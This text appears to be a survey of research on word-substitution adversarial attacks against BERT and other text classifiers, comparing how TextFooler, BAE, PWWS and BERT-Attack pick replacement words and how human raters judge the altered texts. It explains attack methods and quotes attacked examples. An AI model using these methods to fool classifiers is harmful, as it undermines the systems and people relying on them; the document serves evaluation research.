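### BERT's candidates for "Sets" and "Team"

Chiang and Lee list BERT's candidates for the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", the same headline whose counter-fitted neighbours included "Toys" and "Appliances". Their table sorts the candidates for two of the headline's words by meaning and function. The list for "Team" under reconstruction has 29 entries, and the others have 30.

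| Word | Method | Group | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | Masked prediction | Function words | a, about, and, at, from, no, of, on, or, the, to, with |
| Sets | Masked prediction | Numbers | 000, 1, 1st, 3, 3rd, first |
| Sets | Masked prediction | Announcing and predicting | announced, estimated, named, predicted |
| Sets | Masked prediction | Names | facebook, google, larsen |
| Sets | Masked prediction | Remaining words | def, next, online, possible, top |
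| Sets | Reconstruction | Announcing and fixing | announce, announced, announces, announcing, declares, determines, established, establishes, indicates, specifies |
| Sets | Reconstruction | Other verbs | begins, calls, details, draws, estimates, forms, gives, lays, lists, names, places, reaches, records, stages, starts |
| Sets | Reconstruction | Same verb | set, sets, setting |
| Sets | Reconstruction | Remaining words | of, official |
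| Team | Masked prediction | Organisations and projects | charity, company, foundation, fund, google, group, label, party, project, sector |
| Team | Masked prediction | People | citizen, fan, investigator, investor, pilot, sponsor |
| Team | Masked prediction | Flight and space | helicopter, jet, launch, plane, planet, rocket |
| Team | Masked prediction | Media and computing | blog, computer, line, platform, website |
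| Team | Masked prediction | Remaining words | and, team, to |
| Team | Reconstruction | Groups of people | club, committee, company, country, couple, crew, division, family, firm, group, nation, partnership, party, side |
| Team | Reconstruction | Same noun | team, teams |
| Team | Reconstruction | Remaining words | ballot, boat, button, line, number, of, one, round, site, time, to, weekend, winner |

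When "Sets" is hidden, few of BERT's 30 candidates are verbs. "Announced" would work well in the headline, but most of the others do not fit the grammar, as in "Second Private Team 000 Launch Date". This is possibly because headlines omit articles and other small words, and BERT's training data contained few headlines. Devlin and colleagues took only the running text from Wikipedia, leaving out headers, lists and tables. When few words suit a gap, a list of fixed length fills up with words that are common in any text, and 12 of the 30 here are function words.

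Reconstruction does much better on "Sets". Of the 30 candidates, 22 (including "sets" itself) have the third-person ending that the headline needs, and none of them relates to games. "Announces" and "specifies" are close to the right meaning. But "reaches" changes the meaning, since a team sets a launch date before reaching it, and "places" and "lays" fit a different sense of "set", to put something down.

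The candidates for the masked word "Team" show how strongly a neighbouring word, here "Private", can influence the prediction. Citizen, investigator, investor, jet, plane, company and party all form familiar phrases with "private", and the rest of the headline probably accounts for "rocket" and "pilot". Almost every candidate is a noun, so a part-of-speech filter would let most of them through. Replacing "Team" with "Jet" or "Investor" would keep the headline natural but change the event it reports.

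With "Team" visible, about half of the candidates are words for groups of people, including "crew" and "group". The candidates "weekend", "round" and "ballot" have little to do with a team but often follow "second", the first word of the headline. The reconstruction list for "Private" contains "independent", a suitable word that was missing from the counter-fitted neighbours. It also contains the antonym "public", which counter-fitting had excluded.

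### Keeping the original word in view

Lexical substitution researchers encountered this problem before attack researchers did. Their task is to replace one word in a sentence without changing the sentence's meaning, and they score systems against substitutes that human annotators supplied. Zhou and colleagues proposed a compromise between hiding the word from BERT and leaving it visible. They used dropout to set a random 30% of the entries in the word's input vector to zero, so that BERT receives only partial information about the word and has to rely more on the context.

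They illustrate the difference with a sentence about a birthday gift of wine that is "too strong to drink". The table lists BERT's candidates for "strong" and the results on a standard 2007 benchmark of 201 words, each used in ten sentences. The third column is the share of cases where at least one of 50 candidates matched an annotator's substitute, and the last column is the share where the top candidate did.

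| Original word | Candidates for "strong" | A match among 50 | Top candidate matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | hot, thick, sweet, much | 79.5% | 5.7% |
| Visible | stronger, strongly, hard, much | 90.3% | 9.2% |
| Partly hidden | tough, powerful, potent, hard | 94.2% | 13.1% |

"Hot" and "sweet" are plausible complaints about a drink but don't describe its strength. "Stronger" and "strongly" keep the idea but are ungrammatical after "too". BERT proposes "powerful" and "potent" only when the original word is partly hidden.

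The high figures in the third column are compatible with Chiang and Lee's low counts of synonyms. A list of 50 words counts as a full success even if only one is an accepted substitute and the other 49 are unsuitable. The annotators could also choose words that WordNet does not list as synonyms, so the two studies apply different standards. The unsuitable words matter most for an attack, because an attack searches for whichever candidate misleads the classifier.

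Zhou and colleagues gained far more from a second step, which ranks candidates by how little they change BERT's representation of the whole sentence. They measure the cosine similarity between each word's vector before and after the swap, then add up the similarities, giving more weight to words that BERT's attention links closely to the replaced position. In the wine example, "powerful" scores 0.93, "tough" 0.92 and "hot" 0.86. With this step, the top candidate matched an annotator's substitute in 51.1% of cases when the original word had been partly hidden, 48.6% when it had been visible and 43.3% when it had been hidden. BERT's lists had already contained good substitutes, but BERT seldom gave them the highest probability.

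*A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches* (2020) disputes the low scores for plain BERT, reporting that they contradict its own experiments. There is more agreement that giving the model information about the original word helps. In *Always Keep your Target in Mind*, Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of supplying this information to BERT and other language models, including RoBERTa and XLNet. They found that the models were already competitive at lexical substitution and improved substantially when given the information in a suitable form.

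In BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues leave the word visible, citing Zhou and colleagues as support, but they don't partially hide it or rank candidates by how much each one changes the sentence's representation. They acknowledge in their conclusion that BERT's candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words, and they leave improving the language model to future work.

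## How are replacement words sorted into types, and how many are synonyms?

The candidates for "Sets" and "Team" include many bad words, but a few lists from one headline can't show how common the problem is. To measure it, Chiang and Lee wrote a program that uses WordNet to sort each replacement into one of five types. They ran the program on candidate lists and on the words that attacks actually put into the texts.

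### The five types

Take the word "recommend" in a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". The program works as follows:

1. Identify the word's sense. NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, chooses one of the senses in WordNet. The right one here is "express a good opinion of".
2. Generate the word's other forms. These include inflected forms such as "recommends" and derived words such as "recommendation". All of them count as morphological replacements.
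3. Collect the WordNet synonyms for the chosen sense. WordNet groups "recommend" with "commend", so "commend" is a matched-sense synonym.
4. Collect the synonyms for the word's other senses. "Recommend" can also mean "push for something", as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. WordNet's synonyms for that sense are "urge" and "advocate", which are mismatched-sense synonyms in the review.
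5. Look up the word's antonyms. The program doesn't separate these by sense, because an antonym is a bad replacement in either case.
6. Label every remaining word "other".

The program checks for morphological replacements first, then matched-sense synonyms, mismatched-sense synonyms and antonyms, and puts each word in the first group it fits. This order can classify a valid synonym as morphological. In one attacked news item, "export tax subsidies" became "export taxation subsidies". WordNet lists "taxation" as a synonym of "tax", but the program counts it as morphological because it is also a derived form.

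Chiang and Lee regard only matched-sense synonyms as valid. Morphological replacements keep roughly the right meaning, but most make the sentence ungrammatical. The "other" type covers everything from near-synonyms to unrelated words. For example, "endorse" and "bicycle" would both count as "other" replacements for "recommend", although "I highly endorse it" is arguably no stranger than "I highly commend it".

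WordNet lists words in their dictionary forms, so inflected candidates may not match. If BERT proposes "defines" for "sets", the program reduces it to "define" before looking for a match. It skips this step if "define" is already a candidate. Chiang and Lee describe the step only for BERT's candidates, but it would make no difference to the counter-fitted neighbours of "Sets", because they include both "Define" and "Defines". "Defines" counts as "other" there, even though it has the ending that the headline needs.

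### Synonyms among 30 candidates

Chiang and Lee used the AG-News items on which TextFooler had successfully attacked BERT. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, they built three lists of 30 candidates, one from each source. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type per list.

| Type | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, masked prediction | BERT, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
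| Matched-sense synonyms | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Mismatched-sense synonyms | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Morphological | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Other | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitted vectors yield about one matched-sense synonym for every five lists, or 150 candidates. Reconstruction yields one for every seven lists, and masked prediction yields one for every 12 or 13. Leaving the original word visible to BERT nearly doubles the number of synonyms but also doubles the number of morphological replacements.

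Counter-fitting is designed to push antonyms apart, and none appear among its neighbours. BERT has no such step, but it still produces fewer than one antonym per ten lists. Antonyms are a conspicuous but small part of the problem, at least in news. The count could be higher in reviews, which have more words with an obvious opposite, such as "good" and "bad".

### Words the attacks actually used

An attack could still produce good texts from lists with few synonyms if it picked those synonyms, so Chiang and Lee also sorted the replacement words in the finished texts. The results below are for attacks on BERT with AG-News. PWWS appears twice because the paper gives two sets of figures for it.

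| Attack | Words replaced | Matched-sense synonyms | Mismatched-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Morphological | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 49,510 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 2,380 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 89.4% |
| PWWS (main text) | 26,600 | 20.2% | 75.4% | not given | 3.8% | not given |
| PWWS (appendix) | 26,600 | 16.2% | 73.2% | 0% | 3.9% | 6.7% |

TextFooler's replacements have almost the same mix of types as the lists of neighbours they come from. "Other" words make up 90.7% of the 30 nearest neighbours and 90.9% of the words used, matched-sense synonyms 0.7% and 0.8%, and morphological replacements 5.2% and 5.0%. TextFooler's filters and search therefore do not seem to make synonyms more likely to be chosen, though the comparison is approximate because TextFooler chooses from 50 neighbours, not 30.

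BAE's replacements differ more from BERT's masked predictions. Morphological replacements rise from 1.9% of the predictions to 7.7% of the words BAE used, while "other" words fall from 96.4% to 89.4%. BAE's strict sentence filter may be the reason. However, the predictions are for words that TextFooler replaced, and BAE may have replaced different kinds of words, for which BERT predicts more morphological variants.

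The results barely depend on the victim model. Chiang and Lee repeated the count for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and for two older neural networks, an LSTM and a CNN. Across all four models, "other" words made up 91% to 93% of TextFooler's replacements and 88% to 89% of BAE's. TextFooler's share was 90% on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 88% on the much longer IMDB reviews. TFAdjusted, which has stricter filters, is an exception and uses far more morphological replacements.

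PWWS takes WordNet synonyms from every sense of a word, and about three quarters of its replacements are mismatched. In one item, it changed the headline phrase "Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". "Bailiwick" is a synonym of "study" in the sense of a field of knowledge, as in "nature study", but the headline uses "study" as a verb. In the same item, "A company" became "amp company", because "A" is also the symbol for the ampere.

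The two sets of PWWS figures cover the same total of 26,600 words. The main text lists 5,398 matched-sense and 20,055 mismatched-sense synonyms, while the appendix lists 4,319 and 19,467. The appendix has 1,667 fewer synonyms and places 1,788 words under "other", a type that the main text does not use for PWWS. Chiang and Lee don't explain the difference. They may have looked words up differently for the two counts, for example by reducing inflected words to their dictionary forms in only one. PWWS uses only WordNet synonyms, so it should produce hardly any "other" words, and the appendix probably undercounts the synonyms. By either count, at most about a fifth of the replacements are matched-sense synonyms.

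### The effect of list length

Some of the "other" share follows from the fixed length of the lists, because even a perfect source runs out of synonyms. If a word has *s* synonyms, *a* antonyms and *f* other forms, and *k* is larger than their sum, the smallest possible share of "other" words is

smallest "other" share = 1 − (*s* + *a* + *f*) / *k*

In the example of "recommend", there are three synonyms ("commend", "urge" and "advocate"), four main other forms ("recommends", "recommended", "recommending" and "recommendation") and no antonyms. Even if a perfect source listed all seven words, 23 of its 30 candidates, or 77%, would still be "other". With TextFooler's 50 candidates, the share would be 86%. The observed 91% is therefore closer to the best possible result than it appears.

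News items raise the share because they contain many names, such as "Newall", that have no synonyms. A better test of a source would be what share of a word's synonyms it finds. Chiang and Lee do not report this, so their averages combine cases where a source missed a synonym with cases where none existed.

TextFooler tries every candidate that passes its filters, so each extra "other" word gives it another chance to mislead the classifier. An attack that tried synonyms first could use a long list without necessarily making bad replacements.

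### Errors in identifying the sense

The split between matched and mismatched synonyms depends on NLTK choosing the right sense. NLTK's built-in method, the Lesk algorithm, picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence. In the review, "I highly recommend it" shares no words with "express a good opinion of" or "push for something", so the two senses tie and the algorithm has to choose between them without using the sentence. If it picks the wrong sense, "urge" counts as matched and "commend" as mismatched.

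The counts give some reason to doubt the split between matched and mismatched synonyms. All three candidate sources yield between four and five mismatched synonyms for every matched one. This is unsurprising for counter-fitted vectors, which don't use the sentence, but BERT does use it and should favour synonyms that fit the sense. The ratio for PWWS, which doesn't take sense into account, is 3.7 in the main text and 4.5 in the appendix. If the sense labels were often wrong, the ratios would look alike even if BERT did better. BAE's finished texts have a lower ratio of about two to one, but this is based on only 60 synonyms.

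Sense errors move words between the two kinds of synonym without changing their total. They therefore have little effect on the results for TextFooler and BAE, where both kinds together make up only 4.1% and 2.5% of the replacements. They matter much more for PWWS, because the criticism of that attack depends almost entirely on how its synonyms divide between the two kinds. The printed examples still support the criticism, since they include "bailiwick" used as a verb and "lineage" used for a blood sample.

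### What people propose as replacements

Chiang and Lee acknowledge that a matched-sense synonym can fit poorly in a particular sentence. They still treat a WordNet listing as the minimum requirement for a valid replacement, because they consider a word that is not even a synonym unlikely to preserve the meaning. They did not ask people to check the "other" words, but invite readers to look through the printed candidate lists.

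The replacements people choose suggest that the requirement is too strict. For *What Substitutes Tell Us* (2014), Kremer, Erk and colleagues collected replacements for all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in 2,474 sentences of news and fiction. Each word usually went to six online workers, who saw its sentence and the ones before and after. The instructions asked for replacements that "would not change the meaning", but allowed a more general term, such as "dog" for "dachshund", if workers found nothing better. The workers gave 167,336 responses for 15,629 words, or about 11 per word.

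Kremer and colleagues then used WordNet to look up how each single-word replacement was related to the original word. They counted two words as related if any sense of one was linked to any sense of the other.

| Relation to the original word | Share of people's replacements |
|---|---|
| Synonym | 9.4% |
| Broader term, one step up | 6.6% |
| Narrower term, one step down | 7.5% |
| Broader term, several steps up | 3.2% |
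| Narrower term, several steps down | 3.0% |
| In WordNet, but not related in any of these ways | 68.9% |
| Not in WordNet | 2.1% |

Only the first row would count as synonyms in Chiang and Lee's scheme, and nearly all the rest would be "other". People proposed synonyms more than twice as often as TextFooler did (9.4% compared with 4.1%), but roughly nine in ten of their replacements would still be "other", as were 91% of TextFooler's. A large "other" share therefore doesn't by itself show that an attack's replacements are invalid.

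Kremer and colleagues checked 1,398 of the human replacements by hand, for ten common nouns and verbs, and judged only 38 to be wrong. WordNet misses so many of the good ones because the best replacement depends on details of the situation that a dictionary does not record. For example, one sentence mentions a man's "surprising young charge", and another has a commander caution "his charges" against false hope. Both use "charge" to mean a person in someone's care, but workers proposed "protégé" for the first and "underling" for the second, and neither word would suit the other sentence.

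In attacks, too, the "other" type contains both good and bad replacements, in unknown proportions. In the headline about the private space team, "announces" is a good replacement for "sets", but WordNet doesn't list the two as synonyms. In the Turner Newall item, the "other" words include "Canada" for "Federal" and "percent" for the initial "N", which no careful reader would propose. Human ratings of the attacked texts are better evidence that most of the "other" words are bad.

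### Broader, narrower and parallel terms

Part of the difficulty is that synonymy has no single definition. *The Arabic Ontology* (2022) quotes the definition behind WordNet, which counts two expressions as synonymous in a context if swapping them there does not change whether the statement is true. It objects that "The woman I met yesterday was very smart" stays true if "person" replaces "woman", although the two words do not mean the same thing. Under this definition, WordNet should sometimes accept a broader term as a synonym, but its synonym sets leave such terms out.

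*Synonymy = Translational Equivalence* (2020) separates absolute synonyms, which have exactly the same meaning, from near-synonyms. If *A* is an absolute synonym of *B*, and *B* of *C*, then *A* is also an absolute synonym of *C*. This doesn't always hold for near-synonyms. For example, "accusation" is close in meaning to "charge", and "charge" is close to "cost", but an accusation is not a cost. A word vector that mixes several senses of "charge" could lie near both "accusation" and "cost".

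Research on lexical substitution uses finer categories than Chiang and Lee do. WordNet arranges nouns and verbs in hierarchies, in which a broader term is a hypernym of the narrower terms below it, and those are its hyponyms. Two words are co-hyponyms if they share a hypernym. Arefyev and colleagues illustrate these relations with the sentence "My daughter purchased a new car". *Multilingual Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* (2024) uses the chain from "onion" to "vegetable" to "food", in which each word is a hyponym of the next.

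| Relation | Example | Does a true statement usually stay true? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | car → automobile | Yes |
| Hypernym | car → motor vehicle | Yes, with less detail |
| Hyponym | vegetable → onion | Not necessarily |
| Co-hyponym | car → bike | No |

The last column holds for simple positive statements. Negation reverses the entries for hypernyms and hyponyms. If a recipe contains no vegetables, it contains no onion, but a recipe with no onion may contain other vegetables.

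These categories would divide the "other" type into more and less serious errors. TextFooler replaced "Singapore" with "Malaysia" and "million" with "billion". The words in each pair are parallel terms, like "car" and "bike", and each swap makes the report false. Replacing "Singapore" with "country" would also count as "other" but would only make the report vaguer. Neither Chiang and Lee nor Morris and colleagues sort replacements this way, so it is unknown how many of the 45,008 "other" words that TextFooler used only made the text vaguer.

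The boundaries between types are uncertain even in research on lexical substitution. In *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models*, Arefyev, Sheludko and colleagues (2020) call "vehicle" a synonym of "car". The later version of the study gives "automobile" as the synonym and "motor vehicle" as a hypernym.

Arefyev and colleagues categorize replacements by the shortest path in WordNet between any sense of the original word and any sense of its replacement. They use separate labels for pairs far apart in the same hierarchy, for pairs in different hierarchies, and for words that WordNet does not list with the right part of speech. In Kremer and colleagues' data, words in this last group made up 18% of people's replacements for adjectives and 25% for adverbs. One person replaced the adjective "bright" with the verb "glitter", so people occasionally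 make the kind of grammatical error that is common in the attacks.

They also compared people's replacements with those of several language models. When they combined a model's predictions with the similarity between each candidate and the original word, the shares of synonyms and of direct hypernyms and hyponyms rose for nouns and verbs, while the share of distant co-hyponyms and unrelated words fell. In a sentence about bad weather that ends "there was no phone", the model XLNet ranked "electricity" and "internet" above "telephone". With the similarity score included, "telephone" moved ahead of both.

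### Classes of grammatical error

WordNet relations don't cover most grammar. "Commend" is a matched-sense synonym of "recommend", but it would be wrong in "She recommends it", which needs "commends". Morris and colleagues classified the errors in the finished sentences with LanguageTool, a grammar checker that applies thousands of handwritten rules. They ran it on 3,115 texts before and after attacks by TextFooler on BERT and by the Genetic Attack on an LSTM.

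The checker found more errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the Genetic Attack's. Morris and colleagues list the classes of error that became at least ten times as frequent. They mention six such classes, but their table has seven:

| Error | Example from an attacked text | Count before | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | "want to knew" | 2 | 123 |
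| Pronoun followed directly by an "-ing" form | "we wanting" | 3 | 112 |
| "A" before a plural | "a grates" | 20 | 294 |
| Wrong verb form after a word such as "can't" | "can't compares" | 25 | 328 |
| Noun straight after a pronoun such as "it" | "it game" | 6 | 73 |
| No verb after a word such as "can" | "can appreciative it" | 4 | 46 |
| Wrong verb form after "they" | "they does" | 7 | 78 |

In total, these errors rose from 67 to 1,054, or from about one per 46 texts to one per three. Native speakers seldom make most of these errors, even in careless writing, so the errors could also reveal an attack.

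Several of the examples look like morphological replacements. "Knew" probably replaced "know", and "a grates" comes from a review that originally read "A grating, emaciated flick". Other types can cause the same errors, because a neighbour search can return a plural noun or a past-tense verb unrelated to the original word. A replacement's type therefore doesn't determine whether it causes a grammatical error, or which one. "Canada Mogul" has the wrong meaning, but none of these seven rules would detect it.

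The share of texts with added errors also depends on the dataset. For TextFooler it was 61% on Yelp reviews and 53% on IMDB reviews, but only 28% on single sentences from film reviews. Longer texts have more words to replace, so there are more chances for an error. These figures are probably too low for every dataset, since the checker counts only errors that its rules recognise and misses many wrong verb forms.

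## Do human readers judge these replacements to preserve meaning?

Human readers mostly judge that the replacements do not preserve meaning, though how often they do so depends on what researchers show them and ask them. Estimates of the share of TextFooler's successful attacks that preserve meaning range from about 4% to 43%. Readers give lower ratings to replacements generated by BERT.

### Ratings of whole texts

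Morris and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw the original and attacked texts side by side, in random order, with the differing characters highlighted. They rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each combination of attack method and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 successful attacks. Morris and colleagues proposed that an attacked text should average at least 4 ("agree") to count as preserving meaning.

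TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the Genetic Attack's averaged 2.70, so both fell well short. TextFooler's average combines IMDB reviews (3.41), Yelp reviews (3.05) and single sentences from film reviews (3.37), while the Genetic Attack's comes from IMDB alone. On IMDB, TextFooler scored 0.71 points higher, although it was attacking BERT and the Genetic Attack was attacking an LSTM. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it filters sentences with USE.

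An average near 3, "not sure", can come from a mix of good and bad texts. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attack attempts on film-review sentences, nine of which succeeded. In one, "a passable date film" became "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept. In another, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", and BERT changed its prediction from negative to positive, as a person might well do.

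Workers often disagreed about the same text. On average, the most popular of the five answers received only about five of the ten votes. A single worker's rating is therefore weak evidence, but each average is based on at least 1,000 ratings.

In a separate task, workers saw one film-review sentence at a time and guessed whether it was real or computer-altered. Half of the sentences were originals and half came from TextFooler:

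| Sentence | Judged real | Judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 814 | 186 |
| Attacked | 430 | 570 |

The workers correctly distinguished attacked sentences from real ones in 1,384 of 2,000 cases (69.2%), where guessing would give 50%. They still mistook 43% of the attacked sentences for real ones. This doesn't show that those sentences kept their meaning, because the workers had no originals to compare them with. For example, "just memorable" is odd but passable English, and readers can tell only from the original that the reviewer meant the opposite.

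### Ratings of single replacements

Hauser and colleagues asked workers to judge one replacement at a time. For each of four attacks on BERT, they showed workers 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement, and another 100 pairs in context, as two short text fragments with the changed word highlighted. Workers rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserves the meaning on a seven-point scale, where 5 is "somewhat agree" and 6 is "agree". Ten workers rated each pair of words on its own, and five rated each pair in context.

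| Attack | Average, words alone | Above 5, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, in context | Above 6, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

PWWS's scores drop the most when readers can see the context, because the context lets them notice synonyms with the wrong sense. BERT's replacements score slightly higher with context, as one would expect of words chosen to fit the sentence. This small gain could be chance, though, because the two sets of pairs were different samples.

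Each percentage is based on only 100 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for TextFooler's 24% runs from about 17% to 33%. That is too wide to distinguish attacks with similar percentages, but the difference between TextFooler and BAE is clear.

### From single words to whole attacks

Most attacks replace several words, and one bad replacement can spoil a text. Hauser and colleagues therefore call an attack valid only if every replacement in it is valid, and they estimate the share of valid attacks as

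P(valid attack) = Σ P(*i* words replaced) × *p*ⁱ

The sum runs over all possible numbers of replaced words, *i*, and *p* is the share of single replacements that score at least 5 in the human ratings. With *p* at 24%, the chance that an attack is valid is 24% if it replaces one word, about 6% (0.24 × 0.24) if it replaces two, and about 1.4% if it replaces three.

The formula weights these chances by how often an attack replaces each number of words. In a large run of TextFooler on the AG-News training texts, 11% of the successful attacks changed just one or two words. In the most favourable case, all of these changed one word and all the others changed three, and the formula gives 0.11 × 24% + 0.89 × 1.4%, or about 3.9%. On Yelp, where 26% of the successful attacks changed one or two words, the same calculation gives at most 7.3%.

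Hauser and colleagues estimate that the share of successful attacks that are valid is around 4% for TextFooler, slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They conclude that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks are invalid.

The multiplication assumes that the validity of each replacement in a text is independent of the others. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but argue that it makes their estimate too favorable to the attacks. One of their reasons is that readers who see several changes at once are less likely to accept the whole text, even if each change is acceptable on its own. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

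Their other reason is that the last swap tends to be the mildest, because once a text is close to fooling the classifier, TextFooler and the two BERT-based attacks choose the successful candidate that keeps the sentence most similar. In a text with two swaps, this could mean chances of 34% and 14% where the formula uses 24% for both. The product is then 4.8% rather than 5.8%, so the formula's result is slightly too high. But in a text with one swap, that swap is also the last, so its chance is better than average and the formula's result is too low. One-word attacks supply much of the estimated 4%, so the same effect could also make that estimate too low.

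Valid replacements could also cluster in certain texts, since some sentences are easy to paraphrase and others are full of names and fixed phrases. The estimate would then understate the share of valid attacks. Suppose that replacements are valid 48% of the time in half of the texts and never in the other half. The average is still 24%, but the share of valid two-word attacks is now half of 0.48², or 11.5%, which is twice what the formula gives. At the extreme, if every text's replacements were either all valid or all invalid, about 24% of attacks would be valid whatever their length, and about three quarters of TextFooler's successful attacks would still be invalid.

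### Success rates after human correction

Asking readers about whole texts avoids the independence assumption. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) did this for attacks on RoBERTa classifiers in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. Five annotators, all native speakers or certified at the highest level of English, rated from 1 to 4 whether the original and attacked texts had a similar meaning. A text passed if its average score was at least 2.5. The corrected success rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of texts that passed. The table shows the results for TextFooler with its usual USE filter, based on 100 attacked texts per dataset. The shares of texts that passed are derived from the two success rates.

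| Dataset | Success rate | Texts that readers accepted | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 96.4% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Tweets, hate speech | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |
| Tweets, offensive language | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 8% | 7.2% |

Herel and colleagues write that up to 70% of the attacks' texts should be discarded. In these results, readers rejected as many as 92% of the texts on one dataset, Yelp, and 70% is closer to the average across the four datasets than to that maximum.

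The Yelp result is not far from Hauser and colleagues' estimate, but the result for film-review sentences is about ten times as high. These sentences average about 20 words, and TextFooler replaced 13% of the words, so a typical attack changed two or three. If the replacements were independent, readers would have to accept each one about 65% to 75% of the time to reach 43%, far more often than Hauser and colleagues' workers did.

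Lenient judging explains part of the difference. Annotators were told to ignore typos and grammatical inconsistencies, and they judged whether the meaning was similar, which is a looser standard than whether it was the same. Clustering of valid replacements could explain some of the rest. Because a text with the wrong verb form could pass, the corrected rates are better read as upper estimates.

### Why the attacks' own evaluations looked better

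The papers that introduced these attacks also included human studies, and they drew more favourable conclusions. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, report that these studies had two participants for TextFooler, three each for BERT-Attack and BAE, six for PWWS and 20 for the Genetic Attack. With so few participants, one lenient reader can shift the result considerably. Later researchers have also attributed the favourable results to the questions asked and the length of the texts.

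Morris and colleagues object to asking readers how "similar" two texts are, because an attacked text shares most of its words with the original and readers may call the two similar even when the meaning has changed. This mistake is easy to make because Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made questionnaire with that wording. The argument is reasonable, but Morris and colleagues did not ask readers about both similarity and meaning for the same texts, so they cannot say how much the wording raises the scores.

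Hauser and colleagues' trial run gives more direct evidence that instructions matter. They mixed test pairs such as "good" and "bad" in with the real ones, and many workers agreed that replacing one with the other preserves the meaning, even though the question mentioned meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining, with an example, that two words can fit the same context but differ in meaning. Without such a note, workers may approve replacements because they fit the context, and BERT is good at finding words that do.

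However, annotators can reject many texts even when the question is worded leniently. Herel and colleagues asked only for a similar meaning, and their annotators rejected between 57% and 92% of TextFooler's texts.

Hauser and colleagues also expect length to matter, with workers calling two long documents similar without going into the details when only a few words differ. The available ratings do not show this pattern. Morris and colleagues' workers scored long IMDB reviews (3.41) about the same as single sentences (3.37) and gave Yelp reviews the lowest score. Yelp reviews also fared worst in Herel and colleagues' results, where they were by far the longest texts. Neither study is a good test of the effect, because longer texts usually contain more replacements to object to, and Morris and colleagues highlighted the changes, which made them hard to overlook.

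Another explanation is that many of the original evaluations gave readers an easier task. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, all five attack papers tested whether people still put the altered text in the right category, but only TextFooler's tested whether they thought its meaning was preserved. (Morris and colleagues say the Genetic Attack's paper did too.) TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which means something different but still sounds more like praise than a complaint.

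### Keeping the category and keeping the meaning

Dyrmishi and colleagues measured both with the same participants. They recruited 378 adults, 178 through channels such as LinkedIn and university networks and the rest through Prolific, a website for paid survey work. The texts were film and service reviews of at most 50 words, which nine attacks had altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

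Each participant first saw five attacked and five original texts, one at a time. They labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether a computer had altered it. Later, each participant saw four more attacked texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The table includes a faster version of the Genetic Attack and CLARE, a 2021 attack that also takes replacements from a masked language model.

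| Attack | Category matches the original | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Genetic Attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

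Readers assigned TextFooler's texts to the correct category almost as often as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. But TextFooler's score for preserving meaning was halfway between 2 ("somehow") and 3 ("almost"). Asking readers to judge category rather than meaning probably explains more of the favourable early results than the length of the texts does.

Readers matched the original label for only 55.4% of the texts altered by BAE, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two categories. For the other 44.6%, they chose the same category as the classifier that the attack was supposed to have fooled. Some of this is ordinary error, since readers also mislabelled 11% of the original texts, but in many of BAE's successes the classifier was evidently responding to a real change in the text.

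The four attacks that Hauser and colleagues studied rank in the same order here, with TextFooler first, then PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. The participants, texts and scale differed, so the ranking seems reliable even if the exact percentages are not. Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 21.4% of the originals, close to the 57% and 18.6% in Morris and colleagues' earlier study.

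The absolute scores depend on how Dyrmishi and colleagues chose the texts. They aimed for an even spread from lightly to heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words replaced, which may not match what an attack normally produces. Readers found texts with more replacements less clear and less faithful to the original, but the number of replacements had no measurable effect on the category they chose. The faster Genetic Attack is limited to replacing 20% of the words, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

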